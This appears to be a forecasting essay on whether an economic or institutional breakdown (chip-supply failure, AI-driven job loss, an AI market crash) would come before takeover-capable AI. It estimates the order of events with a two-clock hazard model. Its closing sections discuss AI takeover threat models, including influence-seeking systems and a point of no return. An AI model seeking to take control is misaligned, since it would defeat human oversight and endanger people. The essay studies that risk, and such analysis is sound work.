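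Government support might also change what AI is used for. Chatham House expects companies to move from civilian chatbots and image generators towards autonomous weapons and intelligence analysis. If so, a crash could slow the development of more capable systems while putting existing ones where failures would do more harm.

### What institutional breakdown would do to chip supply

A recession reduces demand for chips but normally leaves the industry able to make them. In 2001 worldwide semiconductor sales fell by about 32%, but chipmakers still introduced smaller and faster circuits over the next few years. Weak companies were able to sell factories to stronger ones because courts enforced contracts and banks moved the money.

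An institutional breakdown could stop the production of AI chips. Nvidia designs these chips but relies mainly on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. TSMC needs lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes the most advanced kind. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, many from specialised suppliers in other countries. Most of the fast memory in AI chips comes from South Korea. Taiwan imports almost all its energy, so its factories depend on shipping.

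Long supply chains are sensitive to small changes in each supplier's reliability. Suppose chip production needs 20 suppliers that nobody can replace quickly. If each has a 99% chance of operating through a bad year, the chance that all of them do is about 82%. If each has a 90% chance, that falls to about 12%. Stockpiles and spare suppliers would help, but a breakdown in several countries at once would weaken both.

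Even brief failures of basic services can also badly disrupt chip factories. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut at a memory-chip factory in Yokkaichi, Japan, disrupted production for about a month, even though Japan had engineers, spare parts and a working grid to restart it. A country with daily power cuts might be unable to make advanced chips at all, however much a government or company was willing to pay.

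The effect of a breakdown on AI development depends on where it happens as well as how severe it is. If Taiwan's institutions failed, the supply of new AI chips would fall sharply even if every American AI company were thriving. TSMC's factories in Arizona would replace only part of the lost supply. A similar breakdown in a country with no important part in the chip supply chain might barely slow frontier development. Compute could therefore stop growing without a worldwide breakdown, but a serious breakdown in most individual countries would not be enough to stop it.

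The end of the Soviet Union shows what can happen to advanced research when a state fails. The Soviet space shuttle Buran made its only flight in 1988, and the programme ended in 1993. Russia kept launching Soyuz rockets, an older design, partly with foreign money. Between 1990 and 2000, the number of researchers in Russia fell from about 990,000 to 430,000, as people moved abroad or took other jobs. Russia kept much of its existing technology but lost a good deal of its ability to develop more.

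AI development could stall as Russia's space technology did. If the engineers who knew how to run the chip factories had dispersed, money alone would not be enough to restart work on new models, and the delay could last many years longer than the breakdown. But other countries kept developing space technology when Russia could not, and AI companies elsewhere could keep developing AI if the breakdown left the main chipmaking countries intact.

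## How likely an economic breakdown is, and how deep it might be

An ordinary recession would probably slow frontier development only a little, so the depth of a downturn matters as much as its likelihood. AI itself could cause a downturn by displacing so many workers that demand collapses or by disappointing investors.

The first route requires AI that does people's jobs well, whereas the second is most likely if AI doesn't, so we can't simply add their probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI is equally likely to succeed or to disappoint, that demand fails in 20% of the cases where it succeeds, and that markets crash in 60% of the cases where it disappoints. The chance of trouble is 40%, rather than the 80% we would get by adding the two figures, and three quarters of it comes from crashes.

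### How job losses could feed on themselves

Researchers had begun to model the displacement story two years before CitriniResearch told it as fiction. *The recessionary pressures of generative AI* (2024) argues that the effect depends on how much labour AI replaces. A small shift from workers to AI lowers prices, which raises people's real incomes and creates jobs. Beyond some threshold, household income falls, which reduces demand and creates a "productivity overhang" of goods and services that the economy could produce but nobody would buy. *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues, 2024) simulated this process and found that even a moderate rise in the ratio of AI to labour could leave more people without enough work.

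*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) began in March as a stress test of a demand collapse. The December 1 version replaced that model with an analysis of what employment data can exclude, but the March model is still useful because it specifies what a collapse would require.

The loop in that model resembles the one in CitriniResearch's story: lower wages reduce consumption, and companies respond by automating more jobs. People counteract this loop by finding new tasks to do, as they did after earlier waves of automation.

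Such a loop dies out if each round of job losses is smaller than the one before. If every 100 lost jobs lead companies to cut 50 more, the next rounds are 50, 25 and so on, and the total never passes 200. If every 100 lead to another 110, the losses keep growing until something else stops them. In Meng and Chen's model, the outcome depends mainly on how fast AI improves. When it improves slowly, new tasks absorb the displaced workers, but above a certain rate, displacement becomes explosive. That threshold is higher if new tasks appear quickly, if companies adopt AI slowly, or if owners of capital spend more of their income.

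The model starts with wages at 56% of output. Workers spend 85 cents of each extra dollar and owners of capital spend 15 cents, so moving $100 from wages to profits cuts consumption by $70. Other research suggests that owners spend 30 to 40 cents, which would make the fall about $50. Meng and Chen acknowledge that using 15 cents makes the test harsher. They also assume that the richest fifth of households, whose jobs are the most exposed to AI, account for 59% of consumption.

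| Yearly growth in AI capability | Result over ten years, with no policy response | Grade of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Labour's share of income drifts down slowly, as it has in the past | None |
| 20% | Consumption falls by 5% to 12% | A severe recession, possibly a breakdown |
| 40% | Consumption falls by 15% to 30% | Economic breakdown |

Meng and Chen then ran the model 2,000 times with randomly chosen settings. The typical run was benign, but demand fell short by more than 30% in about 14% of runs. That share depends on the range of settings they allowed, so it is not the probability of a collapse. A crisis occurred only when strong feedback, fast adoption and concentrated spending were combined. Otherwise, the model's results were close to the estimate of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to change output by only 0.7% to 1.6% over a decade.

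The growth rate of AI capability is the hardest of these numbers to interpret. AI's time horizon has grown about sevenfold a year since 2023, far more than 40%, and no collapse has followed. The rate in the model must therefore describe something slower, such as growth in the range of jobs AI can do. Nobody has a reliable way to convert time-horizon growth into that rate, so it is unclear which row of the table applies.

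### What could break the loop

Falling prices could protect people whose wages fell, as critics of CitriniResearch argued, but AI would make only some things cheaper. If those things accounted for a third of a family's spending, their prices would have to fall by 60% to make up for a 20% cut in wages. Meng and Chen proposed checking by 2028 whether prices in AI-exposed industries had fallen by more than wages, which would be evidence against a collapse.

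Owners of capital can also invest the money they don't spend, and investment creates demand. In the March model, if labour's share fell by a tenth, from 56% to about 50%, consumption would fall by about 3.9% of output. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that US spending on data centres and related infrastructure will average about 3.6% of output over the seven years to 2032. If all of that were additional investment, it would nearly offset the fall in consumption.

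Data centre construction could replace workers' spending only while investors kept paying for it, so an economy that relied on it would be vulnerable to a crash in AI shares. Widespread job losses and a crash could then happen together, even though the two scenarios start from opposite assumptions about AI. For example, AI might be good enough to replace many workers while competition kept prices too low for AI companies to repay their investors.

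Public transfers are the most direct remedy, but they take time. In the March model, the depth of a crisis is proportional to the labour share people have lost minus the transfers they receive, which arrive late. If labour's share falls by 3% of output each year and the government always pays out what people had lost two years earlier, the payments are permanently short by 6% of output. With a six-month delay, they are short by only 1.5%.

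Meng and Chen expected interest-rate cuts to take weeks or months, and existing unemployment benefits to respond almost at once. They expected new transfer programmes to take one to three years, and retraining to take three to ten. In their simulation with 20% growth in AI capability, large transfers after half a year kept labour's share above 40%. When transfers were less than a third as large and were delayed by over two years, labour's share fell by more than 40%.

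Central banks might be less able to help than usual. Economists Fornaro and Wolf argue that AI initially worsens the trade-off between inflation and unemployment that central banks face. Later, weak demand could push interest rates down to zero, where central banks could do little more. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment and cutting taxes on labour, which would make workers cheaper to hire and support their incomes.

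A breakdown caused by job displacement therefore seems to require job losses that come a year or more ahead of legislation. That is possible, since new programmes are slow even when politicians agree. But a country would have to do very little for several years to reach the worst outcomes in the model.

### What employment data show so far

Employment data from 2026 show signs of displacement among young workers, but nothing close to a collapse. In the August version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. In November, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI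 had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

The American gap is small relative to the whole economy, though it is large for the people affected. If young workers in the most exposed jobs made up 3% of all workers, a 19% shortfall among them would equal about 0.6% of total employment. The gap could still be an early sign of a larger fall in employment, because companies usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

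Wages might also fall before employment does. In the March version of their paper, Meng and Chen compared 22 groups of US occupations and found that pay grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those more exposed to AI, by 6.5 percentage points for each unit of their exposure score. But the gap was already 3.9 points between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI, and the remaining 2.7 points could easily be due to chance.

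The current version estimates how much job loss studies could miss when they find no effect. Workers report that AI saves them a little over a third of an hour for each hour of work it assists. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by about 0.36 units for each unit of AI-assisted work. In one comparison of US occupations between early 2022 and early 2026, the best estimate was no loss, but the data were consistent with a loss of up to 0.39. A second comparison allowed a loss of up to 0.45. Both limits are above 0.36, so neither comparison rules out that employers are turning all the saved time into job cuts.

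According to the figures Meng and Chen use, AI assisted about 5% of US working hours in May 2025. If employers had cut jobs to match every hour AI saved, they would have removed less than 2% of all work. But the survey of AI use covers only people who have jobs, so if an AI agent replaced someone completely, that person's lost hours would not appear as time saved.

The data are evidence that a breakdown has not already begun. They are a much weaker guide to 2028, because the best AI agents are new and the surveys measure people using AI as a tool. If companies began replacing whole jobs, the past relationship between time saved and employment might not hold.

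### What an AI market crash would cost

The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2026) includes three AI scenarios. In the best, AI raises productivity and growth is strong with little inflation. In another, AI is useful, but chipmakers and other suppliers can't keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise for a while. In the worst, AI or its profits disappoint and investors lose confidence. US investment and Asian exports fall, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens.

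The IMF's worst scenario lowers global growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points, according to 凤凰网. The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast and did not say which scenario was most likely. It expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, as Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. If growth would otherwise have been 3.4% in 2028, the worst scenario could reduce it to about 2.1%. World output would still rise, whereas it shrank slightly in 2009 and by about 3% in 2020.

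The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) describes an earlier, milder scenario, in which a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit reduced global growth by 0.4%. Both scenarios combine an AI market crash with a wider slowdown. Some countries would probably go into recession, but neither scenario is an economic breakdown.

The losses would be uneven. The United States and China account for over three quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment, so a fall in their orders would hit a few exporting countries very hard. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier. Growth has also become more concentrated. Kurtenbach reports that 32 countries now produce 95% of it, down from 54 in April.

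The IMF also noted that a complex AI program going out of control, or someone using one for a devastating cyberattack, could destroy investors' confidence in AI. An alignment failure could therefore cause an AI market crash even if AI had worked as well as investors hoped until then. Such a crash would give governments a much clearer reason to regulate AI than disappointing profits would.

In *The AI boom*, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) think a fall in share prices is likely. They are European Central Bank economists writing in their own names. US shares are close to their most expensive ever relative to companies' average earnings over the previous ten years. Railways, electricity, radio and the internet all changed the economy, and in each case the shares of companies that adopted the technology rose sharply and then fell.

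One explanation for a fall in share prices is that overconfident investors had paid too much. Andersson and colleagues describe another, in which everyone is rational and the technology succeeds. While a new technology is small, investors can protect themselves against its failure by also owning other assets. Once the whole economy depends on it, a failure would hurt nearly everything they own, so they demand a higher return. Share prices then fall unless profits grow fast enough to make up for it.

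Share prices could fall even if AI kept improving, so a crash would not necessarily mean that AI had disappointed. A crash while AI was still improving might do less damage to frontier development, because AI companies' revenue would still be growing.

Andersson and colleagues do not say how far shares might fall or how much output would be lost, but they are more specific about who would be hurt. Households in the euro area have about €440 billion in US technology shares, mostly through funds, and many may not realise how concentrated their savings are. If they withdrew their money after a fall, the funds would have to sell shares, pushing prices down further. Central banks also have less room to cut interest rates, and governments less room to increase spending, than when the dot-com bubble burst.

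Share prices matter more to the US economy than they did in 2001. The IMF puts the value of the US stock market at 226% of annual output, up from 132% then. A 30% fall would now destroy wealth worth 68% of a year's output, compared with 40% in 2001. If people cut their spending by $3 for every $100 they lost, demand would fall by about 2% of output.

A fall in data centre construction would add to this. If spending averages 3.6% of output and then halves, that would remove another 1.8%, although foreign chip suppliers would bear part of the loss. The combined loss would be a little under 4% of US output, before counting any bankruptcies or government help, compared with a 4.0% fall in the 2007–2009 recession. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, thinks people exaggerate the AI boom, because companies announce several years of spending at once and some of it replaces other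 investment. He puts its contribution to US growth at about 0.4 percentage points. If he is right, the direct loss from a construction slump would be smaller.

Debt could make the damage worse. *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 circular deals of the kind Doctorow criticised. These deals exchanged about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Trouble at one important company would therefore reduce the value of this debt as well as its suppliers' income.

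An AI market crash seems fairly likely at some point, and a serious recession could follow. A breakdown on the scale of the 1930s would take much more, such as a banking crisis that governments failed to contain.

### A bet on the crash

Remmelt Ellen, who wants campaigners to use a crash to win restrictions on AI, has bet Marcus Abramovitch $5,000 against $25,000 that one will happen. Three tests based on AI companies' revenue decide the winner. At those odds, Ellen can expect a profit if the chance of a crash is above about 17%. He estimated the chance at 40% in February 2025, which would give him an expected gain of $7,000. If Abramovitch thought the chance was 5%, he would expect to gain $3,500.

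Ellen is losing so far. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times that of a year earlier, so a crash would have to reverse a lot of growth.

Revenue is a strict test, however, because shares can crash while sales rise. Amazon's revenue nearly doubled between 1999 and 2001, from $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion, while its shares lost more than 90% of their value. Ellen could therefore lose his money even if he is right that investors will abandon AI companies.

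### How often economies break down

Past deep depressions give a rough estimate that doesn't depend on any theory about AI. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006), the economist Robert Barro counted every case in which output per person fell by at least 15% from peak to trough. He found 60 in 35 countries over 100 years, a rate of about 1.7% per country per year. The average fall was 29%. With José Ursúa, he later lowered the threshold to 10% and extended the data back to 1870, which gave a rate of about 3.5%.

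| Fall in output per person | Chance per year | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 15% | 1.7% | 16% | 29% |
| At least 10% | 3.5% | 30% | 51% |

These are the chances for a single country if the yearly rate stays constant. They are probably too high for a rich country at peace, because many of the worst cases happened during the world wars. Such falls still occur, though. Greek output shrank by more than a quarter between 2008 and 2013.

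Frontier AI depends on several countries, so a worldwide breakdown matters more than a national one. The Great Depression is the only peacetime worldwide breakdown since 1870. One event in roughly 150 years suggests a chance of about 6% per decade, but a single case is very weak evidence. AI could also raise that chance by causing a crisis, or lower it by making economies richer and better able to survive one.

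Depressions usually end, but the losses can last. Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2013) found in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* that about half of the fall in consumption was later reversed. There might therefore be less money for frontier development than before, even after a typical breakdown ended.

Institutional breakdown seems to be much rarer than economic disaster, but it is harder to estimate because this research measures lost output and consumption, not failed states. The United States in the 1930s and Greece after 2008 both kept collecting taxes and enforcing laws. Germany's democracy collapsed during the Depression, but its state survived and became far more powerful. If one disaster in ten led to institutional breakdown, an invented figure used for illustration, the chance based on Barro's figures would be about 1.7% per country over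 ten years, though most actual breakdowns involved war or occupation.

A financial crash can also bring down a weak state without a very deep depression. In Albania, about two thirds of the population had put money into pyramid schemes, whose debts equaled almost half of the country's annual output by the time they collapsed in early 1997. Protesters took over towns in the south, soldiers and police deserted, and looters emptied the army's weapons stores. About 2,000 people died. Yet output fell by around a tenth that year, much less than in the United States between 1929 and 1933. An Italian-led force arrived in April, Albania held elections in June, and the economy was growing again in 1998.

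## Which comes first: estimating the order of events

The chance that an economic breakdown comes before takeover-capable AI depends on both the yearly chance of a breakdown and how soon such AI arrives. One way to combine the two is to treat the breakdown and the AI's arrival as events that could each happen at any time, then estimate the chance that the breakdown happens first.

### The two-clock model

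This estimate assumes that each clock has a constant hazard rate, or chance per year of going off, with b for breakdown and a for AI. It also assumes, for now, that neither clock affects the other.

Take a single day that begins with neither event having happened. The chance of a breakdown that day is b/365, and the chance that takeover-capable AI arrives is a/365. Both happening on the same day is so unlikely that we can ignore it, so the chance of one or the other is (a + b)/365. If one of them does happen, the chance that it is the breakdown is b/365 divided by (a + b)/365. The 365s cancel, and because the rates are constant the answer is the same on every day:

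chance that breakdown comes first = b / (a + b)

Forecasters usually give a median date for AI instead of a rate. With a constant rate, the chance that AI still has not arrived after t years is e^(−at). At the median, m years away, that chance is one half, so

a = ln 2 / m ≈ 0.693 / m

Suppose, for illustration, that breakdown has a rate of 3% a year and the median for AI is five years away. Then AI's annual rate of arrival, a, is 0.139, and the probability that breakdown comes first is 0.03/0.169, or about 18%. If the median for AI is 20 years away, a is 0.035 and the probability is about 46%.

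| Median wait for takeover-capable AI | Breakdown first, at 0.6% a year | At 3% a year | At 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| 5 years | 4% | 18% | 42% |
| 10 years | 8% | 30% | 59% |
| 20 years | 15% | 46% | 74% |

The 3% rate is close to the historical rate for a single country, and 0.6% is a rough rate for a worldwide breakdown. The 10% column is for people who think the present economy is unusually fragile.

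Real hazard rates change over time, but this affects the estimates only modestly. If AI were certain to arrive in five years, a breakdown with a 3% annual hazard would come first 14% of the time, instead of 18% with a constant arrival rate. If AI were certain to arrive in 20 years, the figure would be 45% instead of 46%.

### From "before" to "instead"

If 30% of breakdowns stopped frontier AI development for good (an invented figure), an 18% chance that a breakdown comes first would mean only about a 5% chance that one comes first and stops development for good. A 46% chance that a breakdown comes first would mean about a 14% chance.

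Even 30% may be too high. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the chances of every condition they thought necessary for AI to do nearly all valuable work as cheaply as humans by 2043, and got 0.4%. That figure now looks too low, but their estimate for depressions is still useful. They put the chance of a depression at about 0.5% a year, or 10% over 20 years, and guessed that half of depressions would delay such AI past 2043. This gives a 5% chance that a depression causes such a delay.

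When they moved the deadline to 2100, they lowered their estimate from 5% to 2%. The longer period makes a depression more likely, but it also gives development decades to recover. At 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one depression between 2023 and 2100 is about 32%, so their 2% implies that only about one depression in 16 would delay AI past 2100. Replacing 30% with that fraction in the five-year example lowers the chance of "instead" from 5% to about 1%.

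### How soon takeover-capable AI might arrive

Most forecasts estimate when AI will reach some milestone other than the ability to take over, usually the ability to do people's jobs. One of the forecasts with the earliest dates is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario. It forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This roughly means that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

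Their main evidence was METR's investigation at Anthropic. They also extrapolated several trends, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does, and most of these pointed to a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028.

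A large survey from earlier in the year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives much later dates. It asked when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a product on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, said 2047.

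Those dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that included, the experts' overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when their conditional chance reaches 62.5%. They gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts that point at about 2057.

| Forecast | What it dates | Date | Breakdown first, at 3% a year | At 0.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 3–7% | About 1% |
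| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | 6% | 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Wide agreement that AGI is on sale | About 2057 | 57% | 21% |

Breakdown is therefore either a long shot or slightly more likely than not to come first, depending on whose AI forecast one believes.

The survey's dates are probably too late. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic. Experts also predicted that the best AI would have a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR had measured one of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts also underestimated it, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. The survey's milestone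 would probably also come later than the first capable system, because a company has to sell the product and a panel has to agree about it.

The short forecasts have weaknesses too. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. Turning an AI that excels at AI research into one that beats experts at everything might require data from many other fields, which could take a long time to collect. He also doubts the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. He calculates that this implies AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

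Mowshowitz (2026) takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Short forecasts have also changed a lot. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the median date given by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. By November 2026 he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The milestones are not identical, but shortening a forecast from five years to one would cut the chance that breakdown comes first from 18% to 4%, even with no new information about the economy.

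Someone unsure which forecast to trust should average the resulting probabilities that breakdown comes first, not the forecast dates for AI. If you give equal weight to Sentinel's forecast and the survey's, your median for AI is about five years away, as in the first example. But breakdown comes first in 6% of cases if Sentinel is right and 57% if the survey is right, so the overall chance is 32%, not 18%. The chance is higher because there is a substantial probability that AI is decades away, which would leave a lot of time for a breakdown.

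### Arrival is not failure

Expert-level AI could outperform professionals at desk work and still be unable to take control, because it needs people to repair its hardware or because its developers watch it closely. On the other hand, AI that is extremely good at hacking and persuasion might be dangerous before it can do every office job. Mowshowitz treats the arrival of a capability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and a visible takeover as separate dates. He thinks people could pass the point of no return in 2027 but probably won't. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who described the gradual and sudden failures discussed earlier, now thinks a takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months.

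Even AI that could take control might never try. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports expert forecasts of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert puts this at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%. These forecasts are only a rough guide to alignment failure because they include misuse and exclude takeovers that kill few people.

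Suppose takeover-capable AI has a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe, and that breakdown comes first 18% of the time and stops development in 30% of those cases. The possibility of breakdown then lowers the risk from 10% to about 9.5%. This assumes that the other 70% of breakdowns leave the danger unchanged, although an impoverished society might handle it worse.

The order looks different for smaller disasters. The same survey asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050 and, if it happens, a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. That implies about a 31% chance by 2035, or roughly 4% a year. If the chance of breakdown is 3% a year, breakdown would come first about 43% of the time. Respondents most often expected such events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks,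 so many of them would not require AI that can take control.

### Why the clocks affect each other

The estimates so far use the same breakdown rate whether AI arrives next year or in 2057. In practice, mass displacement of workers is more likely if AI improves quickly, and a crash caused by disappointed investors is more likely if it improves slowly.

The table gives equal weight to the Sentinel and survey dates again. The breakdown rates are invented, and they average 3% in each row.

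| Link between AI and breakdown | Yearly breakdown rate if AI is close | If AI is distant | Breakdown comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 32% |
| Rapid progress causes breakdown | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| Disappointment causes breakdown | 1% | 5% | 36% |

Breakdown comes first less often when AI progress causes it. If AI is only a year or two away, even a much higher breakdown rate has little time to take effect, and if AI is decades away, the rate is lower than before. A breakdown caused by rapid progress would also be less likely to prevent a takeover.

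When disappointment causes the breakdown, the breakdown comes first slightly more often, but in nearly all the extra cases AI was far off anyway.

A crash also slows the AI clock itself, which makes breakdown more likely to come first. Suppose an AI market crash has a 10% chance of happening each year and halves the AI rate from then on. With a five-year median for AI and a 3% breakdown rate, the chance that breakdown comes first is

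0.03/0.269 + (0.10/0.269) × 0.03/0.099 ≈ 22%

The first term covers a breakdown that comes before any crash or AI arrival. The second covers a crash that slows AI development, followed by a breakdown that still comes before AI arrives. If the crash also doubled the breakdown rate to 6%, the total would be 28%.

Halving the AI rate is a large effect, but plausible if compute grew half as fast. A crash that slowed only the growth of compute for experiments might have a much smaller effect. Tadepalli cites a model in which doubling that growth speeds up overall progress by 24%. If halving it had a similar effect in reverse, progress would slow by about a fifth, and the 18% would rise only to 19%.

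Some shocks would destabilize the economy and delay AI at the same time. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, describes a scenario in which geopolitical tension and economic uncertainty together dry up funding for AI. War over Taiwan would be a much more severe example. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 if AI was on course to transform the economy, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AI past their deadline. They considered war six times as likely as a depression to derail AI, mainly because of Taiwan's chip factories.

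Their 40% is about 2.7% a year if spread evenly. If every such war caused a worldwide breakdown, adding this to the peacetime rate of 0.6% would give 3.3%, slightly more than the rate in the main example. War would therefore raise the chance that breakdown comes first, and a breakdown that destroyed chip factories would be more likely to stop development for a long time. But governments at war might also spend heavily on military AI, which would lower the chance that breakdown comes first if they still had enough chips.

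Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also thought that AI progress would make war more likely, because rivals might attack a country before it could use its lead. Like displacement in the table above, this puts more of the breakdown risk into the years when AI is already close. They advised readers who expected AI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment figures substantially.

### What would change the answer

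The AI date is the most important input for "before" because its estimates vary more than those of the breakdown rate. The median dates above range from about one to 31 years away, while historical breakdown rates range from about 0.5% to 3.5%. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so doubling the wait for AI has the same effect as doubling the breakdown rate. For "instead", the chance that a breakdown stops development permanently matters just as much. If only 30% of breakdowns would do so, the chance of "instead" cannot exceed 30%, however fragile the economy or distant AI is.

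People who expect breakdown first must believe either that powerful AI is distant or that breakdown is extremely likely. If Sentinel is right about AI, breakdown would have an even chance of coming first only at a rate of about 46% a year, which means a 37% chance of a breakdown within the next 12 months. The historical record doesn't support a rate that high. Doctorow and McNamee don't face this problem directly because they doubt that current AI is so powerful, but clear evidence that AI was automating research in many fields would undermine their position. Hammond would have to revise his view less, since he already expects superintelligence to follow breakdown.

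People who think alignment failures do not depend on economic stability can hold that view about existing agents under almost any estimate in these tables. They would have to reconsider it for severe failures if AI progress stalled for several years, because an economic or institutional breakdown would then have a real chance of coming first. They would also need to be persuaded that a breakdown could end AI development rather than interrupt it.

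A crash matters most to people who hope a downturn will make AI safer, and it could come much sooner than a breakdown. At a 10% chance per year, a crash would come before takeover-capable AI about 42% of the time if the median forecast for that AI is five years, but only 18% of the time if it is 18 months. People who accept the shorter forecasts therefore have more reason to hope for a deliberate slowdown than for a crash.

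The opposite order, in which takeover-capable AI arrives before a breakdown, matters most to people who think a downturn makes AI more dangerous. If the risk of breakdown stays at 3% a year, there is a 26% chance of one within ten years of that AI's arrival. Christiano's sudden failure would happen in a crisis like that, with influence-seeking systems already in place. People who hold this view would have less reason to worry if developers learned to detect and remove such systems before a breakdown, or if societies could still run essential services without them.
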